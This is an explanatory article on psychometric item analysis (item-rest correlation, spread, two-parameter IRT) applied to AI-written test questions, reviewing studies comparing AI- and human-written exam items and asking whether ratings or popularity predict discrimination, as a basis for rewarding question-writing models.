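# How to tell whether an AI-written test question separates models, and how to reward the model that wrote it

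## Difficulty, discrimination and popularity

Item analysis is the branch of educational measurement that studies how hard each test question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Its basic statistics date from the early twentieth century, and testing companies still use them to decide which questions to keep, rewrite or drop. AI researchers have more recently applied them to benchmarks, the sets of questions and tasks they use to compare language models.

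Language models can now write far more test questions than a committee could review, so we need another way to pick out the useful ones. Training a model to write better questions also requires a reward, a number that goes up when a question is good. Neither the number of people who like or reuse a question nor how often models disagree on it shows which model is more capable or better aligned (closer in its behaviour to what its developers and users intend), though both are easy to count.

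### The terms

An item is one test question or task together with its scoring rule. Where the test-taker supplies the answer, the definition of an item in the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, includes the scoring rules. The scoring rule matters for AI tests because a wrong answer key (the answer recorded as correct) ruins even a well-worded question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics problems on which roughly one question in twenty is invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original version and second from the top after reviewers revised it.

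The question writer is the person or model that produces items. The panel is the set of models whose answers serve to judge them.

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of the panel that fails it. Psychometricians (specialists in the statistics of testing) usually record the share that succeeds, written p, so a high p means an easy item. ETS defines discrimination as the power of a question "to separate high-ability test takers from low-ability test takers".

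Validity is whether an item measures the trait it is meant to measure. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it more carefully, as a property of one interpretation of a score for one use. For example, a score on a long word problem may be good evidence of reading skill but poor evidence of algebra skill.

Popularity is the approval or attention an item receives through ratings, votes, discussion or reuse. An item can stay popular for years after it stops being useful. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text, is one of the most widely used benchmarks of its kind. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), by 2023 it could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely beyond 2024.

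### Correlating one item with the rest of the test

Nobody can observe ability directly, so item analysts use the test as a stand-in. If the models that solve one item also tend to do well on all the other items, the item probably measures whatever the test as a whole measures. Analysts usually summarize this with a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that shows how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no tendency either way.

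To get the item-rest correlation, count each model's correct answers on every item except the one under study. Call that count the rest score. Take the average rest score of the models that solved the item (M₁) and of the models that failed it (M₀). Then

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

where s is the standard deviation of the rest scores, roughly their typical distance from the average. If solvers and failers do equally well elsewhere, the gap M₁ − M₀ is zero and so is r. If the failers do better elsewhere, r is negative, which is a warning that something is off.

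Many analysts use the total score instead of the rest score. The choice hardly matters on a long test, but it does on a short one because the total includes the item, which therefore correlates partly with itself. If a test has ten items and each is an independent coin flip, each item will correlate at about 0.32 with the total (1 divided by the square root of 10) and at zero with the rest.

For comparison, *EduArt* (2026), an art-history benchmark for language models, rates an item as good if its correlation with the total score is at least 0.30, fair if it is at least 0.10, and poor below that. The total includes the item itself, but with 871 items this has little effect on the correlation. The average was 0.514, with 684 items rated good, 88 fair and 59 poor. True/false questions had the lowest average, 0.245, plausibly because blind guessing succeeds half the time. The remaining 40 items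 have no rating because every model solved them, which left no failing models to compare with.

Correlations between an item and ability are noisier in small panels. Even if an item is unrelated to ability, its measured correlation typically differs from zero, in either direction, by about 1/√(n − 1) in a panel of n models, or 0.38 for eight models. OpenEval, the archive of model answers that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, covers between 11 and 252 models per dataset, so chance alone produces correlations of about 0.3 in its smallest panels and 0.06 in its largest. The noise is greater if many of the models are closely related.

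### Three items with the same spread

Spread is p(1 − p). It is zero when the whole panel succeeds or the whole panel fails, and peaks at 0.25 when the panel splits evenly. People often use it to measure how well an item separates models, but the following example shows the problem with that.

This example uses eight models whose order of ability is already known, from model 1 (the strongest) to model 8 (the weakest). Each of three items is solved by exactly four of them. For the correlation, the strongest model gets 8 points, the next gets 7, and so on down to 1.

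| Item | Models that solve it | p | Spread | Correlation with ability rank | Votes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.87 | 14 |
| B | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 212 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.87 | 90 |

The models that solve item A average 6.5 points and those that fail it average 2.5, a gap of 4. The standard deviation of the points is 2.29 and √0.25 is 0.5, so r = (4 / 2.29) × 0.5 = 0.87. This is the highest r possible here, because a yes-or-no result cannot correlate perfectly with eight different point levels. For item B, both groups average 4.5 points, so r = 0. Item C reverses item A's averages, so r = −0.87.

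Spread cannot distinguish these items because it doesn't depend on which models succeeded. A reward equal to spread would give the writer of C, an item on which the weaker models do better, exactly as much as the writer of A. Spread enters the formula as the factor √(p(1 − p)), and without any spread the correlation is undefined. The gap M₁ − M₀ determines the correlation's sign and most of its meaning.

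The votes are made up, and are included to show that they could be any numbers. Swapping the 14 and the 212 would change no other entry in the table. Votes may still correlate with discrimination in practice, but this would need to be checked.

In practice the true ranking is unknown, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose the whole test consists of A, B and C. Every model solves exactly one of A and C, so its total is 1 plus its result on B. Item B therefore correlates perfectly with the total, even though it carries no information about the ranking. Its item-rest correlation is undefined because every model has a rest score of 1. Items A and C both have an item-rest correlation of −0.71, and we can't tell from the data which of them is the good one. Item-rest correlation works only when stronger models already do better on most of the other items.

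On established benchmarks that condition seems to hold often enough to be useful. Models are commonly summarized by their average score. Truong and colleagues prove that if this score captures everything the answers reveal about ability, every item must correlate positively with the total and no two items may correlate negatively. They send items that break this pattern to a human expert. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid, three signals of this type found the invalid questions considerably faster than ranking by "variance in predictions", a measure of disagreement similar to spread, though none found all of them. Across nine benchmarks, at best 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws, so some sound questions were flagged too.

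### The two-parameter model

A correlation describes one item in one panel. Item response theory (IRT) tries to do better by describing the item itself, with a curve that gives the chance of success at each level of ability. The two-parameter version is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, which analysts usually scale to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

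The companion quantity is information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's Fisher information at ability θ measures how much one answer to the item narrows down the ability of a test-taker near θ. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that it peaks where ability equals difficulty, at a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination. This is why some adaptive tests use Fisher information to choose each next item.

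Compare two items of the same difficulty, b = 0.

| | Success at θ = −1 | Success at θ = +1 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.0625 | 0.037 |

A fairly weak model usually fails the steep item, and a fairly strong one usually solves it. The weak model solves the flat item more than a third of the time, so a single answer reveals little. Information adds up across items, provided that success on one does not affect success on another once ability is fixed, so sixteen flat items give as much information as one steep item at θ = 0. For a very strong model, at θ = 3 (last column), the flat item gives more information than the steep one, because the model is almost certain to solve the steep item and its answer adds little information.

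Suppose a panel with half its models at θ = −1 and half at θ = +1 answers the same two items. On average, half the panel solves each item, and this expected split gives both items a spread of 0.25. Part of that spread comes from real differences between the models' chances of success, and the rest comes from luck in each model's own result. The real differences account for 0.145 of the 0.25 (58%) for the steep item, but only 0.015 (6%) for the flat item. A question writer rewarded for spread would still get the maximum reward for the flat item.

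Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, a dataset of school mathematics answers, list guessing, ambiguous wording and irrelevant complexity as causes of a flat curve. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items in language-model benchmarks had the wrong label. A three-parameter model accounts for guessing by adding a floor below which the chance of success does not fall, and a four-parameter model also lets the curve level off below 1.

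Hofmann and colleagues, like many others, require the discrimination parameter a to be positive. A model with this restriction can't properly represent item C from the eight-model example, where success falls as ability rises. The best available fit is a nearly flat line, so an item that weaker models answer correctly more often than stronger ones can look like an item that barely separates them.

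### A different panel gives a different answer

An item's discrimination depends on the population of models tested. Suppose we keep only the four strongest of the eight models, perhaps because the others are obsolete. Item A had the best correlation of the three items, but it no longer separates the models because all four solve it. Item B's correlation with rank rises from 0 to +0.89, because models 1 and 2 solve it and models 3 and 4 fail it. Among the four weakest models, item B's correlation is −0.89.

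Psychometricians call part of this effect restriction of range, meaning that correlations with ability shrink when everyone in the panel is about equally able. For the steep item in the previous table, success rates differ by 0.76 between models with abilities of −1 and +1, but by less than 0.02 between models with abilities of 2 and 3.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) counts it as an important advantage of IRT that item characteristics do not depend on the sample of test-takers. If the curve is right, a and b stay the same when the panel changes, and only the correlation changes. But no choice of a and b describes item B across all eight models, because success on it falls and then rises again. The parameters also have to be estimated from test-takers' answers, and the paper notes that IRT generally needs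 larger samples than the simple statistics do.

A panel of language models also becomes outdated quickly. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items none of the fitted models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the old parameters cannot rank the items that a new, stronger model soon reaches. Their remedy is to refit regularly with new results. They also excluded fine-tuned and merged models from their panel of 102 because a cluster of near-copies could skew the curves. The 40 *EduArt* items that every model solved also show how results depend on the panel, though the problem is milder. Some models in a weaker panel would probably have failed some of those items, which would have given them a discrimination value.

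A discrimination score used as a reward is incomplete without a list of the models it was measured on, because a question that separates small open models from each other will rarely also separate the two best current models.

### Discriminating and still invalid

A high item-rest correlation shows that an item measures the same thing as the other items, but not what that thing is. For example, a question meant to test whether a model will admit that it does not know something might be written as a paragraph of triple negatives that only capable models can understand. If the rest of the test also rewards careful reading, the item will have an excellent correlation and a steep curve, but it will barely measure honesty. NCME calls this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the trait of interest.

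Hofmann and colleagues found a case where items discriminated well on the wrong trait. They first tried fitting a single ability scale across all six of their benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model called Amber-6.7B gets worse on TruthfulQA as its training proceeds, but when they used the shared scale to estimate its ability from its TruthfulQA answers, the estimate went up. The fit had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that moved with general capability, which hid the model's decline in truthfulness. The researchers went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

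This problem is likely to be worse for alignment than for capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks largely agree with each other, and so do safety benchmarks, but correlations between the two groups are weak or negative. A second analysis, of individual items from 37 of the benchmarks, mostly supports this finding. No single ranking of models can therefore be used to judge every item, and choosing a rest score means choosing which trait to judge an item against.

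Item C seemed backwards because the eight models were ordered by general ability. If we wanted to measure truthfulness instead, and the larger models happened to be less truthful, C could be the best of the three items and A the reversed one. Truong and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics. When a benchmark draws on several distinct skills, a negative correlation no longer implies that a question is faulty.

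Establishing what an item measures takes evidence from outside its own test. An expert can read the question and judge what a model would need to solve it. Researchers can also check whether scores predict performance on a different test of the same trait. Hofmann and colleagues did this by using results on one knowledge-and-reasoning benchmark to predict models' ranks on another. This check can fail if both tests share the same flaw. For example, scores on two honesty tests full of triple negatives would agree even if they mostly reflected how well models parse negatives.

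## AI-written exam questions answered by students

The most direct evidence about AI question writers comes from student exams, where researchers compared AI-written questions with questions written by human experts. The largest study found that both kinds separated stronger students from weaker ones about equally well, but several smaller studies found that the AI-written questions did this less well.

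### The field study in 91 college classes

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, by Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a study in American colleges in the spring of 2025. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took exams that OpenAI's o3-mini had written for their course. In 20 statistics classes, 478 students took questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardized course for high-school students.

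o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions one at a time in a loop. For each one, it received the syllabus, earlier homework or exams, and five AP questions as examples of good work. The same model then judged the question good or bad based on whether it suited the class, differed from earlier questions and tested the subject itself. One rejected question, for a biochemistry laboratory, was about which mistake would get a student's report returned ungraded.

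The loop put rejected questions back into the writer's prompt as bad examples, with accepted questions as good ones, and asked for a new question rather than a repaired one. Once the judge had accepted 20, a final round removed any that didn't suit the course or whose answer the judge disputed. The exam used the ten questions that the judge considered hardest, because the generated questions had seemed too easy in informal checks. The loop used no student answers, so it did not measure discrimination.

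All the students had also taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester, which let the researchers place everyone on one ability scale. They fitted the two-parameter model to both tests together. Mean discrimination (a) was 1.3 for the AI items and 1.2 for the AP items, with an estimated difference of 0.09 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.25). The AI items were much easier, with a mean difficulty (b) of −0.45, compared with 0.35 for the AP items. Students answered about 60% of the AI items correctly and 39% of the AP items.

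The AI exams also gave more information, peaking at 3.85 on average against 2.61 for the AP exams. Most of that gap probably arose because the AP items varied widely in difficulty, rather than from a difference in discrimination. Ten items with a = 1.2 would reach 10 × 1.2² / 4 = 3.6 if they all had the same difficulty.

The study is better evidence about the average item than about bad items. The AI classes averaged 17 students, and each AI exam served a single course, so a typical AI item received only about 17 answers, or somewhat more where several classes shared a course, compared with about 200 for a typical AP item. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of all items. It also requires the discrimination parameter, a, to be positive, so even an AI item that favoured weaker students would receive a modest positive estimate. Isley and colleagues found no AI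 items in the "low" discrimination band, against 2 of the 24 AP items, but this method would tend to give that result even if some of the AI items were poor.

The researchers did not assign classes to the two kinds of exam at random, and they had human-written questions for only one subject. They also assumed that each student's ability stayed constant over the semester. If the classes with AI exams learned a different amount than the others, the comparison would be biased.

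### Exams where AI items discriminated less

AI-written questions did worse than a consultant paediatrician's in a test at two Australian universities (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026, *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*). Microsoft Copilot wrote 120 questions in March 2024 from little more than a one-line request. An examiner picked 25 for accuracy and range of topics. The examiner's only edits were to correct spelling and grammar and put the answer options in alphabetical order. The paediatrician wrote another 25 questions, and 159 medical students took the combined test.

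The study used the discrimination index, which is the success rate among high-scoring students minus the rate among low-scoring ones. It averaged 0.19 for the AI items and 0.29 for the human ones. The p-value was 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if there were no real difference. According to the paper's text, 56% of AI items and 26% of human items fell below the minimum of 0.20, but its table lists 11 of 25 (44%) and 6 of 25 (24%). The 56% appears to be the share of AI items that passed.

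The gap between AI and human items was widest among the worst items. The five best AI items had an average index of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for the five best human items. The five worst AI items averaged −0.07, compared with 0.11 for the five worst human items. Three AI items had a negative index, and no human items did.

Copilot was an early system, and nobody edited its questions. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which drafted 30 items that medical educators then edited. Educators also wrote 30 items themselves on the same topics. In Singapore, 73 doctors preparing for a national exam answered all 60. They rated both sets as equally clear and relevant, but the mean item-rest correlation was 0.09 for the AI items and 0.18 for the human ones. The p-value for this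 difference was 0.04, just above the 0.025 threshold that the researchers had set because they were running two tests.

Six AI items and three human ones had negative correlations. Some of these may be due to chance, which typically moves a correlation by about 0.12 in a group of 73. Reliability, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how consistently a set of items ranks people, was 0.38 for the AI set and 0.60 for the human set. The researchers estimated that a test would need 116 such AI items to reach a reliability of 0.70, but only 48 such human items.

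The AI items seem to have measured the same knowledge as the human items, but with more noise. Doctors' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.49, which is about the highest correlation expected between two tests with reliabilities of 0.38 and 0.60 (√(0.38 × 0.60) = 0.48).

A study for the IEA, which runs the international TIMSS tests of mathematics and science, used many more items than the college study. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in Polish for fourth-grade pupils. They mixed these with real TIMSS questions and gave them to about 1,200 pupils, each of whom answered part of the set. Their statistical model, unlike the one in the college study, allowed discrimination to be negative.

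| Problem | Generated items (of 96) | TIMSS items (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination (a between 0 and 0.5) | 11 | 6 |
| Too easy (b below −2) | 14 | 4 |
| Too hard (b above 2) | 18 | 1 |

Misplaced difficulty was the most common of these problems. Multiple-choice mathematics questions were often too easy, and science questions that asked pupils to write their own answer were often too hard. Asking GPT-4o for "more challenging" questions did not reliably help, because GPT-4o produced more very easy questions as well as more very hard ones. Letting experts choose a third of the questions improved the difficulty of the science questions, but the experts had chosen three of the four questions with negative discrimination.

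The generated set also contained near-duplicates. Pupils' answers to the two questions were more alike than their ability could explain in four pairs of generated items, but in no pair of TIMSS items. Both questions in one pair asked for the area of an 8 cm by 5 cm rectangle. The second question in such a pair adds little information, so summing the information from each item overstates how precise the test is.

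The researchers call their results a "worst-case scenario" because the generated questions were edited only to fix obvious errors, while TIMSS questions go through years of trials and revision. The generated questions still measured nearly the same ability as the real ones, with an estimated correlation between the two abilities of 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

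In three other studies of medical exams, AI-written and human-written questions did not differ significantly in discrimination. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (Ahmed, Kerr and O’Malley, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 220 questions, and teaching staff rejected 31% of them. The researchers gave 142 medical students 50 of the remaining questions and 50 human-written ones, in two separate exams. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026), a GPT model with extra training on the department's teaching materials wrote half of a regular exam for 157 students. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) tested 82 students and 46 physicians on radiology and related subjects.

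The table below compares these three studies with the two medical studies that found weaker AI items. Only Sze and colleagues published an interval for the difference. The other intervals are estimates calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and p-values.

| Study | Items (AI / human) | Mean discrimination (AI / human) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 25 / 25 | 0.19 / 0.29 | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
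| Sze and colleagues | 30 / 30 | 0.09 / 0.18 | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 50 / 50 | 0.24 / 0.28 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Hölzing and colleagues | 15 / 14 | 0.08 / 0.09 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) |
| Linde and colleagues | 24 / 24 | 0.29 / 0.27 | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |

The family medicine and radiology studies report correlations and the other three report the discrimination index, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. Even so, the studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest, because a true deficit of 0.04 for AI items would fall within all five intervals.

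A non-significant result can be compatible with a large difference as well as with none. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that reviewed AI questions "do not perform any differently", but their interval extends to −0.10, the size of the gap in paediatrics. Their counts also suggest a difference among the best items. Similar numbers of AI and human items scored above 0.2 (32 and 33), but only 12 AI items scored above 0.3, compared with 24 human items. The paper gives 0.3 as the usual requirement for graded exams. A standard test on the counts above 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.02, although a single cutoff is weaker evidence than a comparison of all the scores.

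In the anaesthesiology exam, the two sets of items were about equally poor at separating students. More than 90% of students solved 9 of the 14 expert items and 6 of the 15 AI items. If 95% of students solve an item, its discrimination index cannot exceed 0.05 / 0.27 = 0.19, even if everyone who fails is in the bottom 27% of students (the low-scoring group in this study). Hölzing and colleagues dropped one expert item before the comparison because its index was −0.22, but kept three AI items with negative indices. Including the dropped item would lower the experts' average from 0.09 to 0.07, slightly below the AI average.

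Linde and colleagues followed good practice by registering their hypothesis in advance, but they predicted no significant difference, and a smaller study is more likely to confirm that prediction. A better way to show equality is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If items vary as much as they did in family medicine, where the standard deviation was 0.15, narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 70 items of each kind, which is more than any of the five studies had.

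Pooling studies could help, but few have been available. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of health education, covers 15 studies from a search up to November 2024. Only eight of them gave the questions to students. Each comparison of discrimination between AI and human items used just two studies, and all of the AI items in those comparisons came from ChatGPT 3.5. The pooled difference was −0.07 for the discrimination index (interval −0.34 to 0.20) and −0.05 for the correlation (−0.21 to 0.11). These intervals are so wide that AI items could be much worse or much better than human ones. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome, mostly because it was imprecise, indirect or at risk of bias.

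### Why the results differ

The age of the writing model may explain some of the differences between these results, but not all of them. The meta-analysis covers ChatGPT 3.5 and the paediatrics test used a free chatbot from early 2024, while the college study used a later reasoning model. But the family medicine study used the newest model, and its AI items did poorly. All the models that wrote questions in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a weak guide to what current models can do.

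Human editing and selection also affect the results. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, studied GPT-4o's questions for a Swiss national exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Reviewers approved 23 of its 90 drafts, compared with 15 of 25 drafts by experts. Twelve of the AI items were used in the exam, which 304 candidates took. The discrimination of these items did not differ significantly from that of the expert items (p = 0.66). This result covers only items that passed a strict selection. If a model were rewarded for each question it wrote, the three quarters that reviewers rejected would count as well.

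Editing didn't fix the family medicine items, perhaps because editors mostly catch wrong facts and unclear wording. Sze and colleagues suspect the distractors (the wrong options) were the problem. If hardly anyone picks them, students who don't know the answer can find it by elimination, which makes the item less discriminating. At least three of the four distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of the doctors in 17 of the 30 AI items and 13 of the 30 human items, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was in the same direction in the paediatrics test, where 47% of AI distractors and 35% of human ones fell below the 5% mark.

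Some AI items were too easy for the group. In the Swiss exam, candidates answered 84.7% of the AI items correctly, against 73.5% of the new expert items and 69.4% of older ones from the question bank. But easiness can't fully explain why AI items discriminated less, because those in family medicine did so despite being somewhat harder than the human ones.

In the college study, the human-written AP questions may have been too hard. Lucky guesses on hard multiple-choice questions may have lowered the AP questions' estimated discrimination and made the AI questions look better by comparison. The human questions used for comparison also varied between studies, from TIMSS questions with years of testing behind them to questions written by a single paediatrician and not peer reviewed.

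Each study uses so few questions that one or two bad ones can also change the result. Removing one ethics question from the family medicine test raised the reliability of the AI-written set from 0.38 to 0.45. Isley and colleagues mention two earlier comparisons, with 36 and 207 people, that reached opposite conclusions about whether AI-written or human-written questions discriminate better.

### What carries over to panels of models

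The main lesson for AI benchmarks is that a question can pass expert review and still fail to separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so it has to be tested by collecting answers. Any model that writes questions in bulk may also produce near-duplicates, whether students or models answer them.

As with models, how well a question discriminates among people depends on who answers it. In the study by Linde and colleagues, the human items had an average discrimination of 0.27 for students and physicians combined, but only 0.18 for students alone and 0.24 for physicians alone. The AI items showed the same pattern. Mixing the groups widened the range of ability, as adding much weaker models to a panel would. In the Swiss exam, the same questions discriminated better among junior candidates than among senior ones.

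The numbers from student exams do not carry over to language models. The average correlation of 0.51 in the art-history benchmark *EduArt* is far above anything in the medical exams, but this doesn't mean its questions are better. Language models can differ in ability far more than doctors preparing for the same exam do. Distractors may also work differently, because a good one for students exploits a common human misconception that models may not share.

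These exams had many test-takers but few items, because people get tired. Models can answer thousands of questions, but a panel may contain only a handful of models, many of them closely related. With so few test-takers, each item's correlation is very noisy. A study of models could therefore include enough items to compare two question writers but still be unable to tell which individual questions are good, which is a serious problem if the reward depends on each question separately.

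For these exams, no model had to write questions for test-takers as capable as itself. The students were still learning the subject, and experts could check the answer keys. To separate the strongest models, a model has to write questions near the limit of what it can answer, where its answer keys are least reliable.

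## Whether people's and models' opinions of a question predict its discrimination

One reader can judge a question in perhaps a minute, before anyone has answered it, but measuring the question's discrimination requires answers from many test-takers. If readers' approval predicted discrimination, we could reward the model as soon as it wrote the question.

Readers can also notice faults that don't show up in the statistics. Huang, Hancock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Selecting student-authored questions for summative assessments* that a poor question can have a high discrimination index if the strongest students settle on the least wrong option and the answer key lists that option as correct. A good question can also have a low index, if strong students fall for a subtle wrong option that average students never consider.

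The evidence is fairly good that readers can catch faulty questions, but poor that they can tell which of the sound ones will discriminate.

### Expert ratings in the IEA study

Before their field test in Polish schools, Muszyński and colleagues asked ten experienced teachers, five for mathematics and five for science, to rate a pilot set of questions. The set contained 80 questions written by GPT-4o and 20 real TIMSS questions for each subject. The table shows how well the teachers agreed, measured by Gwet's AC, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

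| What the teachers judged | Agreement, mathematics | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one correct answer | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Factually correct | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Clear to a pupil | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Wrong options reflect real mistakes | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Right difficulty for the grade | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Useful in a school test | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Attractive to pupils | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The teachers mostly agreed about things they could check on the page, but agreed much less about whether a question was attractive or ready to use. This is partly because they rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, where exact agreement is harder to reach than on a yes-or-no judgement. But the judgement about wrong options was also yes-or-no, and the science teachers hardly agreed on it.

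Two of the generated questions illustrate the difference. One asked for 123 + 456 and listed the right answer, 579, twice, which any careful reader will notice. Another asked for 15 + 27 and offered 32, 52 and 62 as wrong options. A teacher suggested replacing two of them with 41 and 43 to better match the mistakes pupils would make. That prediction about pupils is probably right, but only their answers could confirm it.

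On average, the teachers preferred the TIMSS questions to the generated ones. In mathematics, TIMSS questions scored 4.22 out of 5 for attractiveness, and generated ones scored between 3.63 and 3.89, depending on how many examples GPT-4o had received. In science, the scores were 3.77 and 3.00 to 3.15. The teachers also called more of the TIMSS questions ready to use (66% against 46–63% in mathematics, 58% against 39–51% in science), though most of these differences were not statistically significant. In the later field test, the generated questions included more weak discriminators, so the teachers had preferred the source whose questions discriminated better.

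That comparison averages about a hundred ratings for each group of questions, so much of the disagreement about individual questions cancels out. A reward for each question wouldn't have the benefit of this averaging. The teachers rated a pilot set, not the field-test questions, so their ratings don't show which individual questions would discriminate. The closest thing to a test on individual questions is the experts' selection from the field-test questions, which included three of the four with negative discrimination. A random third of the questions would include at least three of those four about one time in nine.

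### The algorithm-aversion study

Ratings can also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the question. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026) looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a computer's, among medical students at the University of Bonn. A lecturer and GPT-4o each wrote 20 questions on the same 20 topics in neurophysiology. The researchers split the 40 questions into two blocks, each with ten from each source, and told the students that a medical educator had written one block and ChatGPT the other, so half of the labels were false.

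In a practice exam, 145 students answered questions written by GPT-4o and by a lecturer, and rated each one from 1 to 7 on its relevance to their exam preparation and on its wording. They answered 77% of GPT-4o's questions correctly and 48% of the lecturer's. The two sets discriminated about equally well, with an average item-rest correlation of 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for the lecturer (p = 0.51). The researchers had predicted that the AI questions would discriminate less, as ChatGPT 3.5's had in their earlier study.

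The odds of a higher rating for wording were 43% lower under the ChatGPT label, while the question's true origin made no significant difference. The ChatGPT label also slightly lowered relevance ratings, but students found the questions GPT-4o had actually written more relevant than the lecturer's. The odds of a higher relevance rating were 20% greater for GPT-4o's questions under the human label and 58% greater under the ChatGPT label. The researchers suspect that students liked these questions because they were easier and so threatened their self-esteem less. Students' attitudes to AI, and how much they said they knew about it, made no clear difference to the effect of the label.

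All these effects are small in practice. Average ratings stayed between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7, and most students gave 6 or 7, which leaves little room to tell questions apart. The label effect is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. Each question appeared under only one label, so the label comparison used two different sets of 20 questions, and the statistical model allowed for differences between students but not between questions. If a few clumsily worded questions were in the ChatGPT block, the result would look like aversion to the label.

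Still, a reward based on these ratings would favour a writer whose questions were easier, or passed for human work, even if they discriminated no better. The paper does not report the correlation between ratings and discrimination across the 40 questions, which would be the most direct test. Discrimination varied widely within each set (standard deviations of 0.17 for the lecturer and 0.12 for GPT-4o), so there were differences for the ratings to predict.

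### Star ratings in a GPT-4o course test

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course on natural language processing. The 45 students who took the test also rated each question from one to five stars. A question's discrimination correlated at −0.24 with its average rating, so questions that separated students better tended to get slightly lower ratings.

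The correlation of −0.24 is weak evidence because it comes from only 17 questions, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly −0.65 to 0.27. Another five questions were excluded because every student answered them identically.

More seriously, the researchers fitted one scale to the exam answers and star ratings together. The star ratings for all 22 questions rise along that scale, but success on 10 of the 17 exam questions falls, so the scale seems to measure mainly how generous a student was with stars. If so, an exam question's "discrimination" is how much better generous students did on it, which is not useful here. The paper reports an average discrimination of 0.75 and concludes that the questions are comparable to human-written ones. But the 17 values it lists average −0.13, and the students took no human-written test for comparison.

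The simpler counts are more trustworthy. A question's average star rating correlated at 0.48 with the share of students who answered it correctly, and at 0.95 with the share who called it "reasonable". So these students, like those in Bonn, tended to prefer questions they could answer. They also gave fewer stars to questions they found ambiguous or complicated, which suggests that ratings can help catch unclear questions.

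The students gave lower ratings than the experts, averaging 3.8 stars against 4.5. They knew that GPT-4o had written the whole test, and their instructor had told them that their critiques would count for more than their scores.

### PeerWise

PeerWise, a free website run by the University of Auckland, is probably the best place to look for a link between ratings and discrimination. Students use it to write multiple-choice questions and to answer, rate and discuss their classmates' questions. According to *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), students at 3,000 institutions had published about seven million questions there. The site collects both ratings and answers, but searches of the web and research databases found no study that correlates PeerWise ratings with discrimination question by question.

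Opinions of a question may predict its discrimination only weakly. In its guidelines, Edinburgh Napier University asks students to judge whether a question is good enough for a final exam and whether its explanation would help someone who got it wrong. A good explanation helps people learn, but it doesn't affect discrimination if test-takers see it only after answering. The university also tells students not to let a question's difficulty affect their rating. According to a post on PeerWise's own website, a student complained that ratings distinguished poorly between questions, and this did seem to be a problem in that course.

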